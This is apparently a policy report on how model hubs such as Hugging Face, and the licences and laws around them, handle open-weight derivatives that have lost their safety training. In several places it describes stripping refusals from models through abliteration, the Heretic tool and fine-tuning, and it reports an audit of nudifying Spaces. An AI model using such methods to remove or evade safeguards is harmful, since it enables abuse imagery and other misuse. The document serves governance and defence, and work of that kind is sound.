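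A model's stated purpose is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. "Offensive" is a normal word in the security industry, where companies hire people to attack their own systems and find the weaknesses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR in a report carried by WYSU that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in this kind of research. A model with a bland name may be just as capable of an attack. A hub that judges models by their labels will mostly catch honest or careless uploaders, because anyone else can edit the description.

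Labels are easy to check, though, and removing models openly advertised for crime makes them harder to find, so the GLM-5.3 case doesn't show that Hugging Face was wrong to act on the name. The case is a reason to test the models that remain and to tell uploaders which rule a removed model broke.

### The AI Forensics audit

The July 2026 audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin most clearly showed the weakness of relying on reports. Hugging Face already banned non-consensual sexual images, so the audit in effect tested whether the site enforced the ban.

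To look for safeguards, the researchers first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% of these showed signs of checking the output before returning it, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The researchers then tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked most relevant, and seven complied with a plain request to undress someone. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

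The test covered only nine models and one prompt, but a plain request with no trickery is the easiest kind to refuse. The 3% figure is less certain because GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code, and it could find only checks written by the Spaces' creators, not any that Hugging Face ran centrally. The audit also excluded private and gated Spaces.

To find out what users wanted, Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each prompt and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A second language model classified 73% of these as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about six in ten of all requests) sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and another 6.7%, or roughly 50, targeted a minor.

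The researchers regard these as low estimates, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. But the estimates could be too high if people who got an error message reworded the request and tried again, since removing exact duplicates would not catch that. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Even if the true share were half as large, undressing people would still be a common use of these tools.

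Hugging Face received the findings before publication, and the researchers included some of its feedback in their report. According to jitendra.co, Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's questions about its moderation. A month earlier, when the publication Transformer asked about tools for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, the company said it acts on content that people report. That is consistent with its policy, but the audit suggests that relying on reports had left many such tools available.

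In a letter of 30 July, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked what review and approval process Hugging Face applied before an image-editing Space became publicly accessible. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content. On 5 August the researchers added that they had built a prototype that finds such Spaces automatically.

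### Civitai, GitHub and ModelScope

Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, responded to a similar problem in 2025 by banning all models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors and reports that users moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

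Moderators can apply Civitai's rule without working out what a model's maker intended. They can usually recognise a model of a celebrity from its name or sample pictures, without running it. But the rule also covers models that people would have used only for harmless portraits or satire. No equally simple rule exists for lost refusals, because a language model that has lost them looks the same as one that hasn't until someone runs it.

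GitHub, the main site for sharing software, also judges projects by their purpose, but it defines purpose more broadly than Hugging Face does. It forbids projects that are designed for, promote or suggest using AI tools to make sexual images of people without their consent, sexual material involving minors, or violent extremist propaganda. It considers context, including how a project's makers have configured and marketed it. Configuration is better evidence than a label alone because it affects what the software does. The policy's list of AI harms does not include removing a model's refusals, and GitHub hosts Heretic, the program that automates this removal.

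ModelScope, Alibaba's model hub, must follow Chinese rules on online content, which also restrict political material. Those rules could count against a model like R1 1776 for the answers Perplexity trained it to give, even if it were safe by every other standard. One hub may therefore accept a model that another rejects.

### Services that test the finished model

OpenAI and Microsoft have both offered to fine-tune their models for customers. The customer supplies training examples, the company trains the model, and the customer uses it through the company's servers without receiving the weights. Both companies said in 2025 that a fine-tuned model had to pass a safety evaluation before the customer could deploy it.

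OpenAI's fine-tuning guide listed 13 categories, including illicit activity, instructions for self-harm, hate, and sexual content involving minors. If a model failed on more examples in a category than that category's threshold allowed, OpenAI blocked the model and told the customer which category was responsible. The guide did not give the thresholds, so customers could not tell how much deterioration OpenAI would have tolerated.

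Microsoft's Azure service checked both the data and the model. Before training, it screened the customer's examples and stopped the job if it found harmful content above a set severity. After training, it simulated conversations with the fine-tuned model and measured how often the replies were harmful. The harm categories were violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Customers could not deploy a model that exceeded the acceptable rate.

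It makes sense to test the model as well as the data, because Hsiung and colleagues showed that harmless-looking examples can undo safety training. But Azure's categories did not include hacking or weapons, so a model that had become more likely to help with either might have passed both checks. A hub that copied Azure's test would miss much of the cyber misuse that people worry about with GLM-5.3.

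These tests were absolute, with a fixed limit for each category. A fixed limit is easier to justify in a closed service than on a hub, because the company safety-trained the base model itself and can choose a limit that the base meets. A customer whose model fails then can't reasonably blame the base model.

OpenAI and Microsoft have even larger practical advantages, few of which Hugging Face has with the models it stores. They know which base model each customer started from and offer only a limited number of them, so they can build one set of tests and reuse it. Customers' training fees can cover the cost of testing. Because the weights stay on the company's servers, blocking a model prevents its use, and the company can withdraw a model later if it finds that the tests missed something.

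Some inference hosts, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, run weights that customers upload. In 2025, their upload instructions covered compatibility, such as file formats and supported architectures, and their terms of use restricted what customers could do with the models. Neither company's instructions required a safety test like OpenAI's.

An inference host that serves customers' fine-tuned models could run a safety test more easily than a hub could. It already has the model loaded on suitable hardware, it charges for use, and it can switch the model off. Often it won't know what the base model was or how the customer trained the derivative, which makes it difficult to compare the two, but it can still apply a fixed limit. Hugging Face is in the same position with the Spaces it runs on its own computers, so it could start there before trying to test three million stored models.

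## What the base model's licence says about derivatives

A hub may not need its own rule to refuse a derivative if the base model's licence already forbids what the uploader did. A licence is the developer's permission to use, alter and share the model, and it can include conditions. A few licences for open-weight models forbid removing safety measures, but the most common ones allow any alteration.

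*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted the licences of 500 leading models. Apache 2.0 applied to 223 and MIT to 63, so these two permissive licences covered 57% of the models. About 21% had use restrictions, either in a custom licence or, for Google's Gemma, in a separate policy.

### Llama

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) lets people alter the model, share the result and own their modifications. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include a copy of the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama". They must also follow Meta's use policy, which is part of the licence.

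Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bars any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Abliteration fits that description. The clause would forbid little if, as an uploader might argue, the policy governed only what people use Llama 4 to do and editing a model didn't count as using it.

The word "intentionally" protects someone whose recipe fine-tune lost its refusals by accident. But the policy also requires people to tell end users about known dangers of their AI system. If a hub tested the recipe model and sent its maker the results, the maker would know of the danger, and not telling users would arguably be a breach. The Llama terms could therefore support a warning label even if the hub had no ground to remove the model.

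Meta may terminate the licence after a breach, but termination is not automatic. If Meta terminates it, the uploader must delete the model and stop using it. The policy gives an email address that anyone, including a hub, could use to report violations.

Not all of Meta's newer models carry such limits. Meta released the 30-billion-weight Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a much larger model, for which the company wrote a new licence and added extra safety training because the weights would be open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reports that this licence includes a use policy and extends to derivatives and the model's outputs.

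### Gemma and OpenRAIL

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* require anyone who distributes a derivative to include the same limits on use in their own agreement with users, as an enforceable provision. The definition of a derivative includes a different model trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it. Google may terminate the agreement if it is breached, and reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", although it has no obvious way to disable a copy stored on someone's own computer.

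Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* applies to Gemma and its derivatives. It prohibits uses such as promoting crime, as well as attempts to override or circumvent safety filters. It is unclear whether the ban on circumventing filters covers abliteration, because a safety filter usually means a separate program that checks requests or answers, while refusals are part of the model's trained behaviour.

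None of this applies to the latest generation of Gemma. On 2 April 2026, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that Gemma 4 would use Apache 2.0. A hub that wants to rely on the licence therefore has to know which generation a derivative came from, and "based on Gemma" on a model card doesn't identify the generation.

OpenRAIL is a family of licences that combine free access with a list of forbidden uses. The best-known version, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, came out in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Like Google's terms, it requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its use restrictions. OpenRAIL licences were rare at first, covering 0.54% of Hugging Face's model repositories in late September 2022, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*.

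CreativeML OpenRAIL-M forbids harmful uses such as exploiting minors, but not the removal of safeguards. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that developers often train a model to refuse the requests their use policy prohibits, and much of the policy takes effect through those refusals. Someone who removes them and uploads the result has disabled that protection without yet using the model for anything the licence forbids.

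### Nvidia's guardrail clause

The strictest clause is in the Open Model License of Nvidia, the hub's prospective owner. Under the October 2025 version, a person's rights "automatically terminate" if they bypass, disable or "reduce the efficacy of" a safety guardrail in the model without replacing it with a similar one that suits their use. Nvidia doesn't have to send a notice or even know about the breach.

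The clause doesn't mention intent. If trained refusals count as a guardrail, someone whose recipe fine-tune made an Nvidia model refuse less would lose the right to distribute it, just like someone who had abliterated it. That seems harsh, given how many of the fine-tunes Han and Takahashi tested had lost some safety. An Nvidia text from April 2025 was harsher because it made no exception for a replacement guardrail. The exception helps a company that runs the model behind its own filter, but it is less useful to someone who uploads bare weights, since whoever downloads them may run them without a filter.

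Nvidia (2026) has since released a different agreement, the Open Model Agreement, on 2 April 2026, the same day Google announced the change for Gemma. It has no guardrail clause and grants an irrevocable licence that ends only if the user sues over copyright or patents. The Nvidia Community Model License still forbids bypassing guardrails, so a hub would have to check which licence came with each Nvidia model before acting on that model.

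### MIT and Apache

The MIT licence requires people who share a model to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 adds a few conditions, such as marking changed files. Neither licence restricts what people do with the model, so both allow them to remove its refusals.

A developer can't easily fix this by publishing a use policy next to an Apache licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* argues that the Apache licence grants broad rights unconditionally and lists every condition for passing a work on, which "leaves no doctrinal room for downstream use limitations". If the policy and the licence conflict, the licence often prevails.

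Many Chinese developers use these licences. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a catalogue page for a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, lists the MIT licence. Exceptions include a DeepSeek licence that limits use.

| Terms | Do limits on use reach derivatives? | Is removing safety measures forbidden? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Yes | Yes, if intentional | Meta may terminate |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | Yes, and distributors must pass them on | Circumventing "safety filters" is; refusals are a doubtful case | Google may terminate or restrict use |
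| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Yes, and distributors must pass them on | No | The developer may restrict use |
| Nvidia Open Model License (October 2025) | Yes | Yes, even if accidental, unless the maker adds a similar guardrail | Rights end automatically |
| Nvidia Open Model Agreement (April 2026) | It has none | No | Rights end if the user sues over copyright or patents |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | They have none | No | The copyright holder can object to missing notices |

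All of these terms give the right to enforce mainly to the developer, but a hub might still have duties. Meta's licence binds anyone who distributes "any portion" of the Llama materials, and Google's terms define distribution to include any sharing with a third party. On a literal reading, a hub that offers a derivative for download is a distributor and must not let others break the terms. A hub would probably answer that the uploader distributes the model and the hub only provides storage.

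### How restrictions disappear down the chain

A clear restriction helps a moderator only if the derivative still carries it. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences that models on Hugging Face declared with those of their parents. Licences tended to become more permissive, although the researchers had expected restrictions to persist or accumulate. For example, models under the Llama 3 licence generally came earlier in a family than models under Apache 2.0. Some of these changes departed from the parent model's terms. The researchers suggest that people's preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply with licences, though carelessness could produce the same pattern.

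*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models, 364,000 datasets and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses by putting the application under a permissive licence. This figure covers only applications, so the rate for derivatives on a hub could be higher or lower.

Changing a derivative's licence label doesn't remove the original conditions. Someone who fine-tunes Llama 4 owns the modifications and can offer them under Apache 2.0, but can't waive Meta's terms for the original weights. Anyone who then builds on that derivative may not know those terms exist. For example, someone who quantises an abliterated Llama labelled "apache-2.0" hasn't removed any safety measure themselves and may honestly believe they have complied with the licence.

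Adapters are harder to classify because an adapter file contains none of the base model's weights. Google's definition of derivatives includes all "works based on Gemma", so it probably covers them. Nvidia's 2026 agreement excludes from its definition works that "remain separable from" the original, which might exempt an adapter even from the duty to include the licence.

Software could find many of the wrong licence labels. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they found in applications. A hub could run something similar on every upload that names its base, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to run the models. But the check would detect licensing errors rather than lost safety, so it would flag a harmless recipe model with the wrong licence tag and pass an abliterated Llama whose maker had copied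 every notice correctly.

### The same edit on two models

Suppose someone uses Heretic to remove the refusals from a Llama 4 model and from GLM-5.3 Flash. Each model complied with 5% of a set of harmful requests before the edit and 90% afterwards. The person uploads both models with truthful descriptions and all the required notices.

For the Llama derivative, the hub can point to a specific term that the uploader has broken. It can report the model to Meta and either wait or disable the download while Meta decides. If the hub's own rules require uploads to comply with the base model's licence, it can remove the model without involving Meta. None of this requires running the model, because the uploader has admitted removing the refusals. A behavioural test would matter if the uploader denied it.

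The hub can check that the GLM derivative includes the copyright notice and the MIT licence text. Both are there, so the licence gives the hub no further ground to act. To refuse the model, the hub needs a reason from its own content policy or the law.

The two models have lost the same amount of safety on this test, and the one the hub can't act against may be the more dangerous. Lambert estimates that without two American releases in October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Not all of those are under MIT or Apache, but a hub that relied on licences alone would often restrict weaker models while being unable to act against stronger ones. It would also give people who make uncensored models a reason to start from a permissively licensed base, and they would lose little by doing so when such good ones are available.

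### Whether the terms would hold up

A licence permits something that the owner could otherwise legally forbid. For software, the power to forbid comes from copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US appeals court held in 2008 that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for copyright infringement. It is much less clear whether copyright covers model weights at all. US copyright protects what a human author creates, and an automatic training process sets the weights. A developer could answer that people chose the data and designed the training, but that may not amount to authorship of the resulting weights.

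*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, 2024) concludes that model weights are largely not copyrightable, so there may be nothing to license. A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads a relabelled copy may never have seen the terms. Henderson and Lemley add that US courts may reject contract claims that would recreate copyright protection where the law provides none.

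Trademark law gives Meta one argument that doesn't depend on the weights. Its licence lets makers of derivatives use the Llama trademark only to meet the naming requirement. If Meta terminated the licence, it could object to the name, although the maker might just rename the model.

Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce these licence terms. Lambert calls Meta's new Muse licence "unproven in court" and expects the company to pursue only egregious violations. He also notes that almost no one obeys Meta's "Built with" requirement for Llama. Suing a hobbyist, who may be anonymous, would bring in little money and annoy the community that makes an open model popular. It would also risk a ruling that the weights have no protection, which would weaken the licence against large companies too.

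A hub can avoid most of these problems by making compliance with the base model's licence a condition of using its site. It would then be enforcing its own agreement with the uploader, so it wouldn't have to show that anyone owns the weights. The uploader also couldn't easily claim to be surprised by the terms, since they came with the model the uploader chose to alter.

Hugging Face has relied on an upstream licence at least once. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face staff removed a fine-tuned model that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. They cited a custom condition in the licence of one of the components behind the model, on the ground that people were clearly using the model for political purposes. The approach is therefore practical, but in this case it led a hub to remove what may well have been political satire because a software developer had disallowed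 it.

A hub that enforced every licence in full would have to apply many rules unrelated to safety. Meta's policy also bars military uses, and it withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. The hub could more easily defend enforcing only clauses against removing safeguards and publishing a list of the licences that contain one. Under Nvidia's ownership, it would also have to show that it enforced Meta's clause and Nvidia's own equally strictly.

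## What the law requires of a hub

When the base model's licence permits everything, a hub that wants to refuse a derivative must rely on its own rules or the law. Most of the relevant laws treat a hub like any other website that stores users' files, but Australia's include a category for hubs.

### Australia's "model distribution platforms"

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can set binding standards for parts of the internet industry. Its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) covers a wide range of websites and apps, wherever their owners are based, so far as people in Australia use them. These include "model distribution platforms", services that let users upload machine learning models and whose purposes include making those models available. Hugging Face fits this description. The standard took effect on 22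 December 2024, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025).

Hubs' main duties concern two kinds of material. One is child sexual exploitation material. The other is pro-terror material, which includes instruction in carrying out a terrorist act. Text counts as well as pictures, so the duties can apply to language models. Four provisions matter most for derivatives:

- Section 13(3) makes the hub write a condition into its terms of use. For each model, the account holder must have taken "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people will use it to generate either kind of material. The terms must also let the hub remove a model that someone has used in this way.
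- Section 13(5) obliges the hub to enforce that condition once it becomes aware of a breach.
- Section 15(4) obliges the hub to take appropriate action, such as limiting access, once it becomes aware that someone has used a model to generate or distribute such material.
- Section 22(2) requires systems that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to use the service for such material. The hub must add technology, such as scanning for key words, where that is appropriate.

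None of these mentions refusals, but section 13(3) could easily affect them. Training a language model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions is an obvious step to reduce the risk. Someone who abliterates the model undoes that step and will find it hard to argue that they took appropriate steps of their own. A hub employee who reads a model card advertising that the model refuses nothing may already be aware of a breach.

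What counts as "appropriate" depends on the risk and on the scale and reach of the service, so eSafety can expect more of Hugging Face than of a small hub. It also depends on what the model can do. A tiny model that no longer refuses harmful requests but can't give useful information about explosives poses little risk, so a hub might reasonably leave it online.

Section 13(5) may reach beyond child abuse and terrorism. A hub's terms must also require users to respect its community standards, and the duty to enforce covers breaches of that requirement. On a literal reading, if Hugging Face adopted a rule against derivatives that had lost safety, Australian law would oblige it to act on every breach it learned of. A court might read the duty more narrowly, because the standard's stated object is limited to certain illegal material. A hub should still consider this possibility before adopting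 a strict rule that it plans to enforce only occasionally.

### What Australia leaves out

Several of the standard's duties don't apply to hubs. Hubs don't have to assess the risk of illegal material before they start operating, though they do if they later make a material change to the service. They also don't have to detect known child abuse images or known pro-terror material, or to employ enough qualified safety staff.

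The most important omission is a duty to test models. A "high impact generative AI" service, such as a website that produces sexual images on request and lacks adequate controls, must regularly test its models for the risk that people will use them to generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. A note to the definition of a hub excludes hubs from this category, even if they let users run models on the site. So a company that offers an unsafe image model on its own website may have to test it, while Hugging Face can run the same model in a Space without that duty. This is hard to justify, since Hugging Face has the same control over a Space as the company has over its website.

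Section 22(2) is the closest Australian law comes to making hubs screen models. It applies before anyone complains, and a hub could partly comply by searching new uploads for words associated with child abuse. It probably doesn't require a behavioural test, because the standard explicitly requires testing for generative AI services but not for hubs. The *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) from eSafety, the regulator, describes the duty more narrowly, as deterring people from using the service to "make available or store" the material, and does not mention generating it.

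Hubs also have to provide a tool for reporting illegal material, including material that a user generated with a model from the site. They must investigate reports made in good faith and tell the person who complained what they found. They must also hide that person's identity from other users unless the person expressly agrees to reveal it. Hugging Face's public reports on models fit badly with this rule because they open a discussion that everyone can read. The company could comply by also offering a private channel.

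### eSafety and Hugging Face

In 2025 eSafety approached Hugging Face about its compliance. eSafety said Australians had downloaded models from hubs like Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children and of survivors of abuse. It compared hubs to app stores and called them "gatekeepers" for the distribution of powerful models. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require uploaders to minimise the risk of misuse, which is why its current policy has an Australian clause.

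eSafety can seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million if Hugging Face fails to enforce the new terms. The figure comes from a general formula: the maximum for an individual is 30,000 penalty units, a company can owe five times as much, and in December 2025 one unit was worth A$330. It applies to each contravention. In court, the hub would have to produce evidence of what it did about a breach and why that was appropriate, so it needs to keep records.

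A hub is unlikely to face a large fine over one overlooked model, because eSafety generally pursues systemic failures. It would be more likely to act against a hub that ignored hundreds of credible reports.

The outcome so far is a change to the wording of Hugging Face's terms, which eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) lists among the commitments its work has secured from online services. But the terms make uploaders responsible for minimising risk, and a promise to do so will not deter someone who publishes a model for making abuse images. The change matters mainly because it gives Hugging Face a contractual ground for removal and a duty to use it.

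### The European Union's protection for hosts

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that hosts users' files is not liable for illegal content they upload as long as it does not know about the content. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access. The law also forbids EU countries to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. A national law that made Hugging Face test all three million models for any illegal use would probably break that rule, but an order to find copies of one specific illegal model might not.

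"Illegal content" means information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or through the activity it relates to. Model weights are information, so a model can be illegal content. But no general EU rule makes it unlawful to publish a language model that never refuses a request, and a large safety regression found by a hub does not usually make a model illegal content.

The DSA requires hosts to let anyone send a notice about illegal content. A notice gives the host knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A host can easily do this with a photograph, but it can't tell how a model behaves by looking at a file of weights. A useful notice about a model would therefore have to include evidence of its behaviour, such as a prompt and a description of the output.

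A hub that removes a model or makes it less visible must normally also tell the uploader why, which law or term it relied on and whether it used automated tools. The uploader then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the hub may not leave the decision entirely to software. A hub could therefore use an automatic safety score to find models, but it would need staff to explain and reconsider the score. Hugging Face did not break these rules merely by not telling journalists why it removed a GLM-5.3 derivative, because a hub owes that explanation to the uploader.

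Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can face further duties, including a yearly assessment of the risks their services create. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises this size threshold because most sexual deepfakes appear on small sites. It also points out that the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal.

In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a website could not use its protection as a host to escape data protection law. The case, *Russmedia*, concerned the owner of a Romanian advertising site on which someone had falsely advertised a woman's sexual services. The court held that the site had to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them. Nobody knows yet whether the same reasoning covers a model fine-tuned on photographs of a named person. If it does, a hub might have to check such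 models before publication despite the ban on general monitoring.

### When the maker of a derivative becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of an AI system or model. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that a provider is whoever develops the product, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. This definition fits the person who uploads a model better than it fits the hub. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission likewise said that a developer that uploads its general-purpose model to someone else's repository is the provider.

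Under those guidelines, as a rule of thumb, people who modify a general-purpose model become providers themselves if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Hardly any derivative comes close to the line. If a developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), someone would have to fine-tune it on about five trillion to cross the line, because each token takes about the same amount of computing in full fine-tuning as in the original training. A recipe fine-tune might use 100 million tokens, 50,000 times fewer, and abliteration needs even less computing.

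The threshold is a poor measure of lost safety, because removing a model's refusals takes so little compute. It would also have a limited effect on the few derivatives that cross it, because providers of ordinary general-purpose models mainly have to document them and respect copyright. Only providers of the most powerful models must evaluate and reduce serious risks.

### The EU's ban on nudifying systems

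In 2026 the EU added a more direct rule, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it for that purpose. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, and the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover.

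The first two prohibitions cover a system if making such images is its intended purpose. They also cover a system that lacks reasonable safeguards against making such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result that can be obtained without significant technical modification. The audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin is good evidence for the second case, since most of the models they tested complied with a prompt that, as Stan notes, was only six words long.

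The European Union lists refusal training as one of the safeguards, so if someone removes it from an image model and publishes the result with no other protection, the derivative could fall under the ban even if the base model does not. Losing refusals doesn't have this legal consequence for language models in general. Under the regulation, the corrections a provider can reasonably make after reports of misuse also depend partly on how the system is distributed, including whether it is released as open source.

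It is less clear whether the ban reaches the hub. The definitions reproduced by Osborne Clarke leave several gaps:

- The ban covers AI *systems*. The AI Act treats a model as one component, which needs others, such as a user interface, to become a system. A Space has an interface, but a bare file of weights may fall outside the ban.
- "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time. A hub that continues to offer something its uploader has already released may be only a distributor, and the ban does not mention distribution.
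- Making a system available has to happen "in the course of a commercial activity", although the system can be free. A hobbyist might argue that uploading a model is not a commercial activity at all.

The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under its prohibitions.

The ban can still affect a hub indirectly. If an uploader breaks it by publishing a nudifying Space, the Space is probably illegal content under the DSA. Once the hub receives a convincing notice, it knows about the Space and must remove it quickly or lose its protection from liability. The AI Act expressly leaves these DSA rules unchanged. Losing the protection exposes the hub to any claim that national law allows against someone who knowingly helps distribute such a tool, but does not make it guilty of the uploader's breach.

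The European Commission has so far concentrated on other companies. On the day the ban took effect, it announced that it had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudifying apps. It did not list Hugging Face, although in July it had said it was examining the audit's findings, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026). The Commission has also published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, that could settle whether the ban applies to repositories.

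Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Eight members appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, while 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifying tool next to the person's biography or portrait. This supports their argument for acting against the tools, since taking down the manipulated images would leave the gateway pages online. The search doesn't show that the tools used models from Hugging Face.

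### The United Kingdom

Legislation the British government introduced in February 2025 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning something made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The word "adapted" covers a derivative that someone fine-tuned for this purpose. The offence does not cover a general image model with weak safeguards merely because a criminal could misuse it. In December 2025 the government promised a similar ban on nudifying tools.

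The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services where users can encounter what others upload, which almost certainly includes hubs. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content swiftly once they become aware of it. Ofcom, the regulator, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

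These duties clearly apply to an abuse image in a dataset or comment, but it is doubtful whether they apply to weights. The act defines "content" to include data of any description, but when it explains what makes content illegal, it refers to words, images, speech and sounds. Weights are billions of numbers, which are none of these. A regulator could argue that the numbers are illegal to possess if they form a prohibited image generator. Until a court decides, a hub can reasonably argue that an ordinary uncensored language model is outside the act.

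Ofcom's best-known AI cases involve nudifying websites and X, whose chatbot Grok undressed people in photographs, rather than model hubs. But the Online Safety Act did lead one hub, Civitai, to block British users in July 2025, saying it could not afford to comply. The block protected Civitai from fines, but anyone with a virtual private network could still reach its models. The UK has also enacted a 48-hour limit for removing sexual deepfakes, according to Shultz and colleagues. That limit applies to finished images and would not require a hub to test the model that made them.

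### The United States

American law gives hubs the most freedom. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Someone harmed by an uploaded model would often have to argue that the hub should not have published it, which is the kind of claim Section 230 blocks.

No appeals court has decided whether weights are "information" in this sense. App stores offer the best comparison, since they also distribute other people's working software. In 2022 a federal court in California held that Section 230 protected Apple, Google and Facebook when they hosted casino-style games, but not when they processed players' payments, because that was their own conduct. By the same reasoning, a hub that stores a model is probably protected.

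Section 230's protection is less certain when a hub runs a model. The law does not protect a company that helps create the harmful information, even in part. If someone uses a Space to undress a person in a photograph, that user supplied the prompt and another user supplied the model, but the hub's computers produced the picture. The hub could argue that it only rented out a machine. The politicians who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces, although their opinion does not bind a court.

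Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or claims under intellectual property law. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but does not make them search for it.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires many platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The duty has applied since May 2026 and covers AI-generated images, but not the models that make them. A victim who found her picture in a Hugging Face dataset could probably have it removed under the act, but she could not use this procedure against a model trained to produce such pictures of her.

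Two other measures might apply to a few derivatives, although neither is specific to model hubs. The NO FAKES Act, introduced in Congress in April 2025, would create liability for distributing a product designed mainly to make unauthorised digital replicas of a specific person. An adapter that reproduces one celebrity's face would fit that description well. A California law in force since January 2026 allows claims against companies that keep supplying services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does. A hub that ran such a site's model could face a claim, but it might argue that Section 230 overrides the state law.

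Neither measure covers a model that has merely become less likely to refuse, so American law leaves the decision about screening language models almost entirely to the hub. Section 230 also bars most claims against a hub for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable.

### China

Chinese rules apply before publication more often than Western ones, but they focus on public services and apps. Since January 2023, app stores have had to check whether apps that generate or alter media have completed the required security assessment and registration. It is uncertain whether a repository such as ModelScope counts as an app store, since it distributes weights rather than finished apps. Network operators must also stop prohibited information they find in users' uploads from spreading. China has no equivalent of the EU's ban on general monitoring duties, so the authorities could order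 a repository to test its models without having to lift such a ban.

### Which rules compel screening

The table separates duties that apply before anyone complains from those that begin when the hub learns of a problem.

| | Duties before a complaint | Duties once the hub knows | Limits on what the state can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Put conditions on uploaders; deter and disrupt child exploitation and pro-terror material | Enforce the conditions; act on misused models | Hubs are exempt from testing models and detecting known material |
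| EU | No general duty to check models; data protection law may require some checks | Remove illegal content quickly or lose protection; give reasons and hear complaints | No general duty to monitor |
| UK | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, which may not include weights | Take illegal content down swiftly | Measures must be proportionate |
| US | None for models | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours; report child abuse material | Section 230 |
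| China | App stores check certain AI apps; unclear for repositories | Stop prohibited information from spreading | No equivalent of the EU's monitoring ban |

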